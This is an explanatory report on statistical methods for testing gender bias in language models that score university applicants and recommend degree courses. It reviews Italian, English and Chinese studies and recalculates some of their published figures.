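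Treating related answers as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. The paper also compares a model with itself, a check that works well here. A researcher can run the female versions twice and treat the second batch as male. The true gap is then zero, so if such comparisons come out significant much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the calculation.

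Miller advises against removing run-to-run variation by setting the model's temperature (which controls how random its choices are) to zero, unless the model will be used that way. If a model has a 60% chance of admitting James and a 70% chance of admitting Emma, at temperature zero it will normally admit both, hiding the 10-point gap. With chances of 49% and 51%, it would reject James and admit Emma, making a 2-point gap look like a 100-point gap. For one-word answers without reasoning, it is better to read the probability of "admit" directly, if the provider makes it available.

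### Testing many models at once

At the 5% level, a model with no gender gap still has a 5% chance of a significant result. If a researcher tests 13 such models and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The same problem arises when a researcher tests one model separately on 13 subjects or 13 wordings.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 13 models, each model's result needs a p-value below 0.0038. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gemma-4-31B favoured women by 0.18 points with p = 0.023, which is significant on its own but not after correction. The correction has to count every test the researcher ran, including any left out of the write-up.

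Bonferroni is strict, so Hoffstedde and colleagues used two alternatives. For their main hypotheses they used the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For results by model they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to limit the proportion of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is no bigger than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant.

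Suppose tests of five models give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. At the 5% level, one result is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could therefore report one, two or four biased models, so the method has to be chosen beforehand. Holm is probably better for claiming that a particular model is biased, and Benjamini–Hochberg for deciding which models to investigate further.

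Checking the results repeatedly as they come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues allowed for this by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones. The Gemini test was among those that stopped early because the evidence was already strong. Tests that stop this way tend to report somewhat too large a gap, because they are more likely to stop when chance has widened it. The effect is probably small here, because the test had already used 1,290 of the 1,500 applications.

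### "Not significant" does not mean "no gap"

In the study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, four of the five models significantly favoured women. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, had a non-significant estimated gap of 0.072 standard deviations in favour of women, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.153. That is compatible with no gap, but also with one as large as DeepSeek-V3's, which was estimated at 0.153 and was significant. The results don't establish that the two models differ, because the difference between their estimates is only about 1.4 standard errors if their errors are independent.

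To show that a gap is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This is called an equivalence test. The interval for GPT-5.4-mini in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* runs from 0.14 points in favour of women to 0.35 in favour of men. If the limit had been half a point either way, the model would pass, and its average gap could fairly be called negligible. Llama's result is better described as inconclusive.

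With enough applications, even a gap of 0.01 points on a ten-point scale will be statistically significant, though it may affect hardly anyone. The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows how large the gap could be and how precise the estimate is.

### Averages that hide gaps

Even a narrow interval around zero can be misleading if the model favours women in some subjects and men in others. Suppose a researcher tests 100 matched pairs in engineering and 100 in nursing, with these invented results:

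| Course | Female average | Male average | Gap (female − male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 6.8 | 7.2 | −0.4 |
| Nursing | 7.4 | 7.0 | +0.4 |
| Both | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |

The model marks down women who apply for engineering and men who apply for nursing, but the two gaps cancel out, so the overall gap is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.74 in each course, both gaps are more than five standard errors from zero and are very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gap depends on the mix of applications. If 80% were for engineering, it would be 0.24 points in favour of men.

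Real tests show a milder version of this. *FAIRE* (2025), which studied how models score résumés, found that the direction of GPT-4o's gender gap varied between professions. Researchers should therefore choose the subjects in advance and report the gap for each. The test must then be bigger, because each subject needs its own 430 pairs to detect a gap of 0.1 points. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between the gaps in two subjects requires about 860 pairs in each, because both gaps are uncertain.

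Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, would stop opposite gaps from cancelling out. But chance alone makes this average greater than zero, so it would need to be compared with the average for a model tested against itself.

### How a small score gap grows near a cutoff

A gap of 0.1 points out of ten sounds trivial, but if a university admits everyone above a certain score, it can decide who gets in. Suppose a model scores 100 applicants in whole numbers, and the male versions get 5 (10 applicants), 6 (20), 7 (40), 8 (20) and 9 (10). For one applicant in ten at each score, the female version gets one point more. The average gap is then 0.1 points, and the effect on admissions depends on the cutoff:

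| Lowest score admitted | Male versions admitted | Female versions admitted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| 7 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| 8 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is largest with a cutoff of 8 because so many applicants score 7, just below it. With a cutoff of 9, the gap is only 2 percentage points, but women are 20% more likely than men to get in. A selective university could therefore have a small gap in percentage points and a large one in relative terms.

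The last column adds up to 10 percentage points, or 0.1. When scores are whole numbers, the admission gaps at all possible cutoffs always add up to the average score gap. If all ten applicants who gained a point had started at 7, the entire 10-percentage-point gap would appear at a cutoff of 8.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that small gaps in average score led to differences in who passed a hiring cutoff. GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 made-up résumés out of 100. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher on average and Black women 0.38 higher, while Black men scored 0.30 lower. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, white women would have been hired 1.4 percentage points more often than white men, Black women 1.7 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. The model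 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average gap could come from a few candidates scoring five points higher or lower, which would move some of them across the cutoff.

A university that uses a cutoff should therefore calculate the gap in admissions at that cutoff as well as the gap in average scores.

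## Which courses and universities models recommend

A student who asks a chatbot what to study usually gets a list of courses, not a score or decision. Researchers have to convert that list into a number to calculate a gender gap, and some measures can miss some kinds of steering. The two most detailed tests, one in Italian and one in English, both found that models steered men towards engineering more than they did women. But the size of the gap depends heavily on who is speaking in the prompt, and recalculating some of the published figures gives different results.

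### Italian requests that differ by a few letters

Benedetto and colleagues asked 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five Italian degree courses. In a typical request, a student said they had to choose a degree but couldn't decide between several courses, without mentioning any interests, grades or school subjects. In the main test, the only gender cue was the ending of a word, such as "indeciso" or "indecisa" for "undecided".

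The researchers put the ending on the noun, the adjective or both, and wrote each version from three points of view, which gave nine requests per gender. They ran each request ten times at each of three temperature settings, so each model gave 270 answers per gender. Those answers are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only nine different requests.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers at temperature zero show what changing the endings can do. The weights in the table belong to the researchers' scoring method:

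| Place | Weight | Masculine request | Feminine request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Computer engineering (STEM) | Computer engineering (STEM) |
| 2 | 4 | Economics and management | Economics and management |
| 3 | 3 | Medicine | Nursing |
| 4 | 2 | Communication sciences | Language mediation |
| 5 | 1 | Biotechnology (STEM) | Psychology |
| STEM score | | 6 | 5 |

The STEM score measures how far a list leans towards science, technology, engineering and mathematics:

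STEM score = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of place i, and sᵢ is 1 if the course in that place counts as STEM and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a list with no STEM courses to 15 for a list with only STEM courses. Because of the weights, a list can also lose points when an engineering course drops from first place to third.

The researchers assigned every course to one of the Italian education ministry's 14 disciplinary sectors and counted seven of them as STEM: mathematics and computer science, physics, chemistry, earth science, biology, civil engineering and architecture, and industrial and information engineering. The non-STEM sectors include medicine, economics and statistics, and agriculture and veterinary science. The masculine list therefore scores 5 for computer engineering and 1 for biotechnology, if biotechnology belongs to biology. If it belonged to medicine, both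 lists would score 5.

The most striking difference between the two lists is that the man gets medicine and the woman gets nursing. The STEM score doesn't capture this difference. Both courses probably fall in the medicine sector, so an analysis by sector wouldn't show it either. These measures could therefore show no gender gap even if a model recommended medicine to every man and nursing to every woman.

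### Measuring the distance between two sets of lists

Benedetto and colleagues compared all the lists for men with all the lists for women using the earth mover's distance. To turn one distribution of scores into another, some share of the lists has to move by some number of points, and the distance is the smallest possible total of share times points. Suppose ten masculine requests all produce lists that score 6, while seven of ten feminine requests produce a 6 and three produce a 2. Then 30% of the lists have to move by 4 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

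Moving 60% of the lists by 2 points would also give an earth mover's distance of 1.2. The distance therefore can't distinguish a few women getting very different advice from many women getting slightly different advice. It also doesn't show whether the men's or the women's lists are more scientific. The gender gap, measured as the difference between the men's and women's averages, can't be larger than this distance.

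Across all models and points of view, the distance between feminine and masculine requests without names was 1.20 points, with feminine requests scoring lower. About 7% of feminine requests produced lists that scored 0 or 1, meaning that they contained no STEM course except perhaps in last place. For the other groups, the lowest scores were typically around 4. Moving 7% of the lists all the way from 15 to 0 would add only 1.05 points to the distance, so some of the other women's lists must have shifted as well.

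### Students, parents and role-play

The overall figure of 1.20 combines three situations that differ a great deal. The baseline in this table is a request with no gendered word:

| Point of view | Feminine to masculine | Feminine to baseline | Masculine to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person ("I am a student") | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Second person ("You are a student") | 2.62 | 2.36 | 0.26 |
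| Third person ("My daughter", "My son") | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| All three | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Most of the headline distance comes from the second-person role-play prompts, which students and parents wouldn't normally write. The distances for first- and third-person prompts average a little over 0.5 points, less than half the headline figure. A distance of 0.5 points could mean that one woman in ten loses a STEM course from the top of her list, or that half of all women have one ranked a single place lower.

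Benedetto and colleagues interpret the smaller first-person and third-person gaps as a sign that developers' training against bias works only in familiar situations, while the associations remain in the model. That is plausible, but a model that plays a typical female student may also be describing which courses Italian women actually choose. This would be a bigger problem for anyone using models to simulate students than for a student seeking advice.

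In the third-person results, the lists for sons were further from the baseline than the lists for daughters. So when a parent asks, the male cue may affect the recommendations more than the female cue. The published distances don't show whether the sons' lists became more or less scientific.

The STEM score also understates how much the recommended fields change, since swapping law for sociology leaves it the same. To get a broader measure, the researchers recorded the position of all 14 sectors in each list and reduced these positions to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps as much of the variation as possible. The first number depends most on where industrial engineering and the social sciences appear. When applicants asked in the first person, the distance between men and women on this measure was 1.05 out of a possible 14.83, or about 7%, compared with 3%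 for the STEM score. A woman who asks in the first person may therefore get noticeably different subjects from a man, even when their STEM scores are nearly the same.

When students wrote in the first person with gender-neutral endings ("student*" or the letter ə), their lists were only 0.22 from the feminine lists on this broader measure, but 0.84 from the masculine ones. The models may associate this way of writing with people who study social sciences. A student who avoids gendered endings to get neutral advice could get advice close to that given to women.

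### Adding a name

Adding common Italian first names raised the distance in STEM scores from 1.20 to 1.73. Because three of the four named wordings for each point of view also contained a gendered noun or adjective, this mostly measures the effect of adding a name to wording that already indicates gender. The figure combines the three points of view, so role-play probably inflates it too.

The paper's abstract states that up to 76% of the bias found with names is already present with gendered word endings alone. That is the highest of three estimates, as the STEM score gives 69% (1.20 / 1.73) and the two compressed sector measures give 76% and 61%. By all three, most of the bias remains when an Italian student leaves out their name. An English-speaking student can write the same request without revealing gender, so the results for endings don't apply to English.

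### Narrower lists for men

Women's lists covered a wider range of subjects than men's, although both groups had the same number of answers and every list had five courses. Men's lists were more likely to resemble one another. Benedetto and colleagues conclude that the models narrow what men see. If so, the models also steer men, because a man who would have enjoyed sociology or teaching is less likely to find it on his list.

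Part of this difference could come from how the researchers combined the results. Feminine requests got very different lists in role-play than in the other two situations, while the lists for masculine requests stayed near the baseline in all three. Combining the three situations would make the women's lists look more varied even if they were no more varied than the men's within each situation. Comparing only first-person requests would show whether the difference remains.

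### Larger and newer models

Smaller models generally had larger gaps. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o mini did worse than GPT-4o, although the pattern didn't hold for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. This matters because students are probably more likely than most users to rely on free services, which often run on smaller models.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the most consistent STEM scores of the 11 models and improved on both Gemini 1.5 models. But Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model tested, was among the least biased on the sector measure.

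The choice of model can matter as much as the student's gender, so two students of the same gender who use different chatbots could easily get less similar advice than a man and a woman who use the same one. On a scale where 5 means that a sector always comes first and 0 that it never appears, medicine scored between 2 and 3 with GPT-4o but close to 0 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The gap between men and women for political and social sciences ranged from 0.5 to 2 points, depending on the model.

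### Master's programmes from three small models

The English test covered universities as well as subjects. Shailya and colleagues built 360 student profiles from three genders (male, female and transgender), three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Each simulated student asked for three universities, with programmes, for a master's degree. Three small open models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered each request ten times. The models didn't reliably return three universities. Each model should have made 10,800 recommendations across its 3,600 answers, but the published totals for the basic prompt are 6,900 for Gemma and 13,176 for Llama.

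The programmes followed familiar stereotypes. Men tended to get engineering and computer science, women social sciences and development studies, and transgender students gender studies and social work. To put numbers on this, the researchers used a measure called academic alignment:

academic alignment = subjects in both sets / subjects in either set

The first measure compares the student's subjects with those of the recommended programme, using five broad areas such as engineering and technology. For a student whose only subject is engineering, an engineering degree scores 1, a degree in engineering management that also counts as social sciences and management scores 0.5, and a degree in social policy scores 0. The second measure, prestige, depends on world rankings. The top university scores 1, and a university ranked 1,200th or lower scores 0.

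| Measure | Student | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic alignment | Women | 0.445 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| | Men | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| | Transgender | 0.354 | 0.626 | 0.724 |
| Prestige | Women | 0.598 | 0.839 | 0.770 |
| | Men | 0.606 | 0.847 | 0.731 |
| | Transgender | 0.573 | 0.858 | 0.705 |

All three models recommended programmes that matched students' subjects better for men than for women, by 0.07 to 0.10. The gender gap in prestige was small, and its direction depended on the model. One place in the rankings changes the prestige score by about 0.0008, so Gemma and Llama recommended universities roughly 10 places higher to men, while Mistral recommended universities about 47 places higher to women. Economic class made a far larger difference. Mistral's prestige score was 0.964 for wealthy students and 0.573 for poor students, a gap about ten times as large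 as its gender gap.

Transgender students had the lowest alignment scores of the three groups under Gemma and Llama, but scored slightly higher than women under Mistral. Their prestige scores were the lowest under Gemma and Mistral and the highest under Llama. The pattern was clearer in the recommended subjects. When the prompt gave only a gender, Gemma and Llama recommended gender studies to transgender students most often, and Mistral recommended social work. These models seem to treat the word "transgender" as a statement of academic interest. The prompts didn't specify whether the student was a trans man, a trans woman or nonbinary, so the results can't distinguish between them.

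The same simplified prompts produced less stereotyped answers for women. Mistral most often suggested computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for both men and women. Llama most often suggested computer science at Cambridge for men and data science at Edinburgh for women.

### Recalculating the scores

The basic prompt doesn't mention a subject for recommendations to align with, and the researchers don't explain which subjects they used. They also tried a version in which the student names a field of study and has an excellent record, so the alignment scores may come from that version. If every student had an engineering background, lower alignment for women would just mean that the models recommended fewer engineering programmes to them.

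The paper also reports alignment scores by gender and by economic class, and the two sets are hard to reconcile. Since each gender and each class has 120 profiles, the average across genders should be about the same as the average across classes. Gemma's two averages nearly match, at 0.437 and 0.431, but Llama's are 0.699 and 0.632, and Mistral's are 0.744 and 0.709. Llama's discrepancy of 0.067 is two thirds the size of its gender gap. The two sets may come from different prompts, or the number of usable answers may have varied between groups. Either way, the direction of the alignment gap is more believable than its exact size.

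Shailya and colleagues also publish a combined score, which should be the average of alignment, prestige and accessibility. Accessibility measures how far the university is from the student's country. The published scores leave alignment out. For men using Mistral, accessibility is 0.1829 and prestige is 0.7310. Their average is 0.4570, which matches the published 0.4569 apart from rounding. For Llama, the sum of prestige and accessibility is divided by three instead of two, as if alignment were zero. This makes Llama look worse than Mistral, although Llama scores higher when both are calculated the same way.

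Putting alignment back in changes which gender comes out ahead. Each figure is the women's score minus the men's:

| Model | Published combined score | With alignment included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| Llama | +0.007 | −0.026 |
| Mistral | +0.027 | −0.007 |

Women do better with two of the three models in the published version, but men do better with all three when alignment is included. The second column is only as reliable as the alignment scores, but it follows the paper's formula more closely.

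It also changes Gemma's published accessibility score for women from 0.1728 to 0.1328, because the published figure looks like a typing error. The published figure would make the universities recommended to women more accessible than those recommended to men, but it doesn't fit the published combined score or the model's overall average. The corrected figure fits both and puts women slightly below men.

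The accessibility score is e^(−λd), where d is the distance in kilometres between two capital cities and λ is 0.0001 for wealthy students. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart, so a wealthy student's score can't fall below about 0.135. But Gemma's published average for wealthy students is 0.125. The calculation must have used different settings from those in the paper, so the paper's accessibility results are best ignored.

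None of this affects the lists of programmes, which are the stronger evidence. But the paper gives averages without confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much of a small gap, such as the 10 ranking places for Gemma and Llama, is due to chance.

### Whether the male or the female cue changes the advice

In the Italian test, the feminine version was usually the one whose recommendations differed from the no-gender baseline. A Chinese study found the reverse when students wrote in English.

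In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) had models rank 16 degree subjects for a high school student who was male, female or of unstated gender. The student gave no grades or interests. The models had rated eight of the subjects, including nursing, psychology and education, as requiring a lot of empathy, and the other eight, including physics, automation and mining engineering, as requiring little. They favoured high-empathy subjects for women and low-empathy ones for men.

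For English prompts that didn't state the student's gender, the estimated odds of a high-empathy subject ranking above any given place were about 14 times those of a low-empathy subject. The ratio was about 23 for a female student and only 1.4 for a male student. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, stating that the student was male had five times the effect of stating that she was female. The relative sizes of these effects were different for the Chinese prompts.

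The two studies probably disagree because the models started from different defaults. The Italian prompts let the model choose any course, and with no gender cue it most often recommended engineering and economics. That left little room for the masculine version to become more technical. The Chinese study's list of subjects had no computer science or economics, and half of it involved care for people, communication or the arts. With no gender stated, the models ranked those subjects near the top, so the male version had more room to shift toward technical ones. The small English-language models also fit this explanation to some extent. When Shailya and colleagues told Llama only that the applicant had a moderate economic background, its most common answer was data science at Edinburgh, the same as for women.

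In the English version of the ranking test, the advice given to men was further from the default than the advice given to women, so a university or chatbot developer can't assume that correcting a gap means changing the advice for women.

The same models also rated how suitable each subject was for women and for men, out of 100. Nursing averaged 88.75 for women and 76.25 for men, mechanical engineering 63.75 for women and 78.75 for men, and law about 83 for both. These ratings suggest where the gaps in the rankings come from, though such a blunt question encourages stereotyped answers.

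### Students who mention grades and interests

Most of these results come from students who said almost nothing about themselves. Benedetto and colleagues deliberately left out other details to isolate the effect of gender, and they leave open whether a student's own preferences would outweigh the model's bias. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model would recommend fewer engineering courses to a woman who says she loves physics and has top marks than to a man who says the same.

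The gap is likely to be smaller for her. In Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues' *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.2, acted as American school counsellors and answered multiple-choice questions about students. One question asked about plans after school, from joining the workforce (1) to attending a good university (4). Some descriptions were vague, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", while others gave details such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance. Adding a demographic label changed the answers by an average of 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it was concrete. Some of the 0.07 is probably chance, because random differences don't cancel out in an average that ignores their direction.

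This is indirect evidence about gender, because Adamczyk and colleagues combined gender with race, in labels such as "Hispanic male", and averaged those results with others for class and immigrant background. The questions also covered how ambitious the advice was but not fields of study, so a model could recommend a good university to everyone and still suggest different subjects to men and women. Concrete details didn't always help, either. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated students with a demographic label 0.29 points higher than unlabelled students with the same average grades.

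Shailya and colleagues report that the three small, older models still recommended many social policy programmes to women and transgender students who said they had an engineering background and an excellent record.

*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) includes an example in which the woman got the arguably more technical recommendations. A man and a woman, each with a master's in computer science, asked Llama 3 what to study next. The man's answer offered courses "for boys like you", starting with business administration and information systems. The woman's answer mentioned that she was "a girl" and started with data science, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. One pair of answers can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a model may mention a student's gender even when the request includes their degree, which is much more relevant.

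Details probably help most when they all point to the same subject. The file that Emma and James share mentions both a care home and a tractor. A model could base its advice on the care home for Emma and on the tractor for James, and both answers would look reasonable. A useful test would therefore include students with mixed interests as well as students with clear ones, and check how often the advice changes with gender in each group.

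Undecided students are still a realistic case to test. A student who writes "I don't know where to start" is more open to suggestion than one who already wants to study physics and may only need help choosing a university. The undecided student also gives the model less information besides gender.

### Newer models and China's application tools

The newest models in the Italian and English tests date from mid-2025, and none of the models in those tests is current at the end of 2026. The journal received the Chinese study in May 2025, so its models are probably no newer. The counselling study used more recent models, and GPT-5.2 had the least bias of the six. For 13 of the 14 demographic labels, GPT-5.2's answers didn't differ significantly from its answers about an unlabelled student. This is encouraging, but a model that treats students equally when rating their prospects might still recommend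 different courses to men and women.

Evidence from career advice suggests that models still steer men and women towards different goals. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested four leading models on advice to job candidates preparing to negotiate. The models recommended lower salary targets to women than to otherwise equivalent men. They also gave flexibility, caregiving and well-being higher priority for women, and pay, mobility and advancement higher priority for men. Negotiating a job offer differs from choosing a degree, but if current models do something similar for school leavers, women could hear more about flexible careers and men more about well-paid ones.

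The largest gap in the evidence concerns China, where there seems to be no published test of whether AI application tools give men and women different lists. Students there choose universities and subjects after the gaokao, the national entrance exam, for which about 12.9 million people registered in 2026. *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (Caixin, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all offer AI agents that help with applications. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites market research in which 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft an application plan.

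Their design may limit the problem. Students enter their scores, provincial ranking, subject combination and preferences, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Concrete details like these reduced bias in the counselling study. Haizhou Wang, Haocong Cheng, Yun Huang and colleagues (2024) interviewed students, parents and experts about one such tool, Quark GaoKao, which estimates the chance of acceptance from exam scores and past admissions data. Gender should have little effect on that estimate. It could more easily affect advice about which subjects would suit a student, particularly if a parent opens the conversation with "my daughter" or "my son".

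AI tools disagree about which universities to recommend, so a test for gender bias has to separate that disagreement from any gender gap. In 2025, the Xinhua reporters Li, Zhou and Zhao posed as a single candidate and asked several tools to recommend nine universities. Only two of the nine matched across the tools. A fair test would therefore compare male and female versions of the same applicant within one tool, running each version several times.

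## University scores and advice across languages

A student in Seoul who asks a chatbot the same question about universities in Korean and in English may get different answers. The Italian results can't show whether language also changes how a model treats men and women, because every request was in Italian. A few researchers have asked models the same question in two or more languages. The test closest to a student's real decision had models score universities, but its gender results are easy to misread.

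### Three universities in six languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an experienced adviser on undergraduate study. They gave each model a student's three target universities, such as Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua, and asked it to consider the advantages and disadvantages of each university, score it out of 10 and explain the score. They sent the prompt in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German.

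A university's score may depend on the other two in the list, so the researchers added each university they studied to the same comparison pairs. Each pair had one university from an English-speaking country and one from elsewhere. The universities came from the 2024 QS world ranking, and each of the nine countries in the main results had at least three in the top 100.

In the example behind the title, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese (清华 is its Chinese name). To see whether this was a pattern, Liu and colleagues calculated a Mean Divergence for each country:

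Mean Divergence = μ_local − μ_global

Here μ_local is the mean score of a country's universities when the prompt is in that country's language, and μ_global is their mean score over all six languages. If German universities average 8.3 in German and 8.0 overall, Germany's Mean Divergence is 0.3. A positive value indicates local-language bias, a tendency to rate a country's universities higher when the prompt is in its own language. Because the overall mean includes the German scores, the Mean Divergence understates the difference between German and the other languages. If all six languages count equally, that difference is 1.2 times the Mean Divergence, or 0.36 points.

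Averaging the published figures for students of unstated gender gives this:

| Model | US, UK, Canada and Australia | China, Japan, France, Germany and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The two stronger models had almost no bias towards English-speaking countries but still had substantial bias towards the others. China's figure was 0.52 with GPT-4 and 0.68 with GPT-3.5. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help, as the average for the five non-English-speaking countries was lower without it in all three models, at 0.25 for GPT-3.5, 0.24 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for Sonnet.

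Part of this could come from models giving higher scores overall in some languages. If a model scored every university 0.3 points higher in Korean, South Korea's Mean Divergence would be 0.25, even if the model didn't favor Korean universities. Liu and colleagues subtract each language's average in their charts, but their formula for Mean Divergence doesn't include that step.

Local-language bias may also be reasonable. Someone who writes in Korean probably speaks it well and may live in South Korea, where a local university would be easier to attend. A good human adviser would take that into account. Liu and colleagues found that the models ranked factors such as reputation and programme in a similar order in every language, and attribute the differences in scores to an implicit national bias. But the default prompt gives no nationality or home country, so the scores may instead reflect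 a sensible guess about the student. Stating the same nationality and language skills in every version of the prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

### What Mean Divergence can't show about gender

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with female and male applicants and calculated a Mean Divergence for each. It is tempting to read a higher figure for women as a sign that women received higher scores. These invented results for Chinese universities show why that would be wrong:

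| Student | Mean score in Chinese | Mean score over all six languages | Mean Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Man | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The two divergences are equal, although the model scores the same universities one point lower for women. The published table compares local-language bias by gender but doesn't include the scores for men and women.

It does contain some information about the gender gap, which a little algebra brings out:

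women's Mean Divergence − men's Mean Divergence = gender gap in the local language − average gender gap over all six languages

Suppose a model scores Korean universities 0.2 points lower for women than for men when asked in Korean, and 0.5 points lower on average over the six languages. The formula gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3, so women have the higher Mean Divergence even though their scores are lower. The published figures can therefore show that the gender gap in the local language differs from the average gap, but not whether women or men scored higher.

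### Recounting the gender results

This table gives women's Mean Divergence minus men's, calculated from the published figures:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| United Kingdom | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Canada | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| China | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Japan | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
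| France | −0.03 | −0.24 | +0.22 |
| Germany | +0.44 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| South Korea | +0.35 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| Higher for women | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4 "exhibits stronger female bias in most non-English languages", but the averages in their table don't support this. GPT-4's average score is higher for women in only one of the five non-English-speaking countries, China, and by just 0.03. They may have meant the spread of the scores, which they show in charts. They also describe Sonnet as the model least affected by gender, but the average difference between women's and men's scores, ignoring direction, is smaller for GPT-4 (0.07) than for Sonnet (0.10) or GPT-3.5 (0.14).

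Sonnet's result is the most consistent, since its local-language bias was stronger for women in all nine countries. The four English-speaking countries share the same English prompts, so the nine countries cover only six languages. If each language were a separate coin toss, all six would agree once in 32 tries, compared with about once in 256 for nine separate countries. With three models, the chance that at least one would show all six languages agreeing is about 9%. The pattern is worth testing again, but it could be luck.

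For some countries, mentioning a gender mattered more than which gender it was. GPT-4's figure for South Korea was 0.33 when the prompt gave no gender, 0.73 for women and 0.75 for men. GPT-3.5's figure for China fell from 0.68 with no gender to 0.48 for women and 0.46 for men. Comparing only women and men would have missed both changes, because their figures were nearly equal in each case.

These results are tentative because Liu and colleagues give no standard errors or confidence intervals. Of the 27 differences in the table, 14 are 0.05 points or less. A difference of 0.4 points, like GPT-4's for South Korea, looks more convincing, but the published figures don't rule out chance even there.

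The paper also doesn't print the female and male versions of the prompt, so how they indicated gender is unknown. Different cues can produce gaps in opposite directions. The default prompt mentions only "a student", but it may not have been neutral in every language, because the ordinary French and German words for a student have masculine and feminine forms. If a translator chose the masculine form, the baseline would have been a male version. Such slips are easy to make even in English, where the researchers' separate prompt about travel advice calls the customer "he".

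The three models date from 2024, so the numbers are not a guide to what a student would get from a chatbot today.

### Degree subjects in Chinese and English

Dai and colleagues ran their subject-ranking test in Chinese as well as English, so the gender gap can be compared between the two languages. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat each ranked the 16 subjects 100 times for every combination of gender and language, which gave 1,200 rankings in total.

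The odds ratios below, calculated from the published coefficients, compare high-empathy subjects such as nursing with low-empathy ones such as physics:

| Student | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 23 | 14 |
| Gender not stated | 14 | 2.1 |
| Man | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| Woman's figure divided by man's | 16 | 25 |

The gap between women and men was wider in Chinese than in English. When the student's gender was not stated, the ranking in English was close to the ranking for a woman. In Chinese it was nearer the middle of the rankings for a woman and a man, and stating that the student was a woman changed it more than stating that the student was a man.

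In the published comparisons with the no-gender student, the gap for high-empathy subjects alone also comes mostly from the male cue in English and from the female cue in Chinese. The female cue multiplied the odds of a higher place by 1.19 in English and 2.70 in Chinese, while the male cue multiplied them by 0.29 in English and 0.52 in Chinese. So a developer who corrected the English advice mainly by changing what men are told would leave a large part of the Chinese gap if they applied the same fix there.

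On another task, stereotyping was stronger in English than in Chinese. Dai and colleagues gave six models 12 short scenes, such as one in which someone comforts a crying person, and asked whether the main character was a man or a woman. When the models were playing a man or a woman, they answered "woman" 87% of the time in English and 71% in Chinese. The researchers suggest that English pronouns and nouns make gender more prominent. That may explain the guesses about the characters, but if it were the main influence on advice, the gap in recommended subjects should also have been wider in English.

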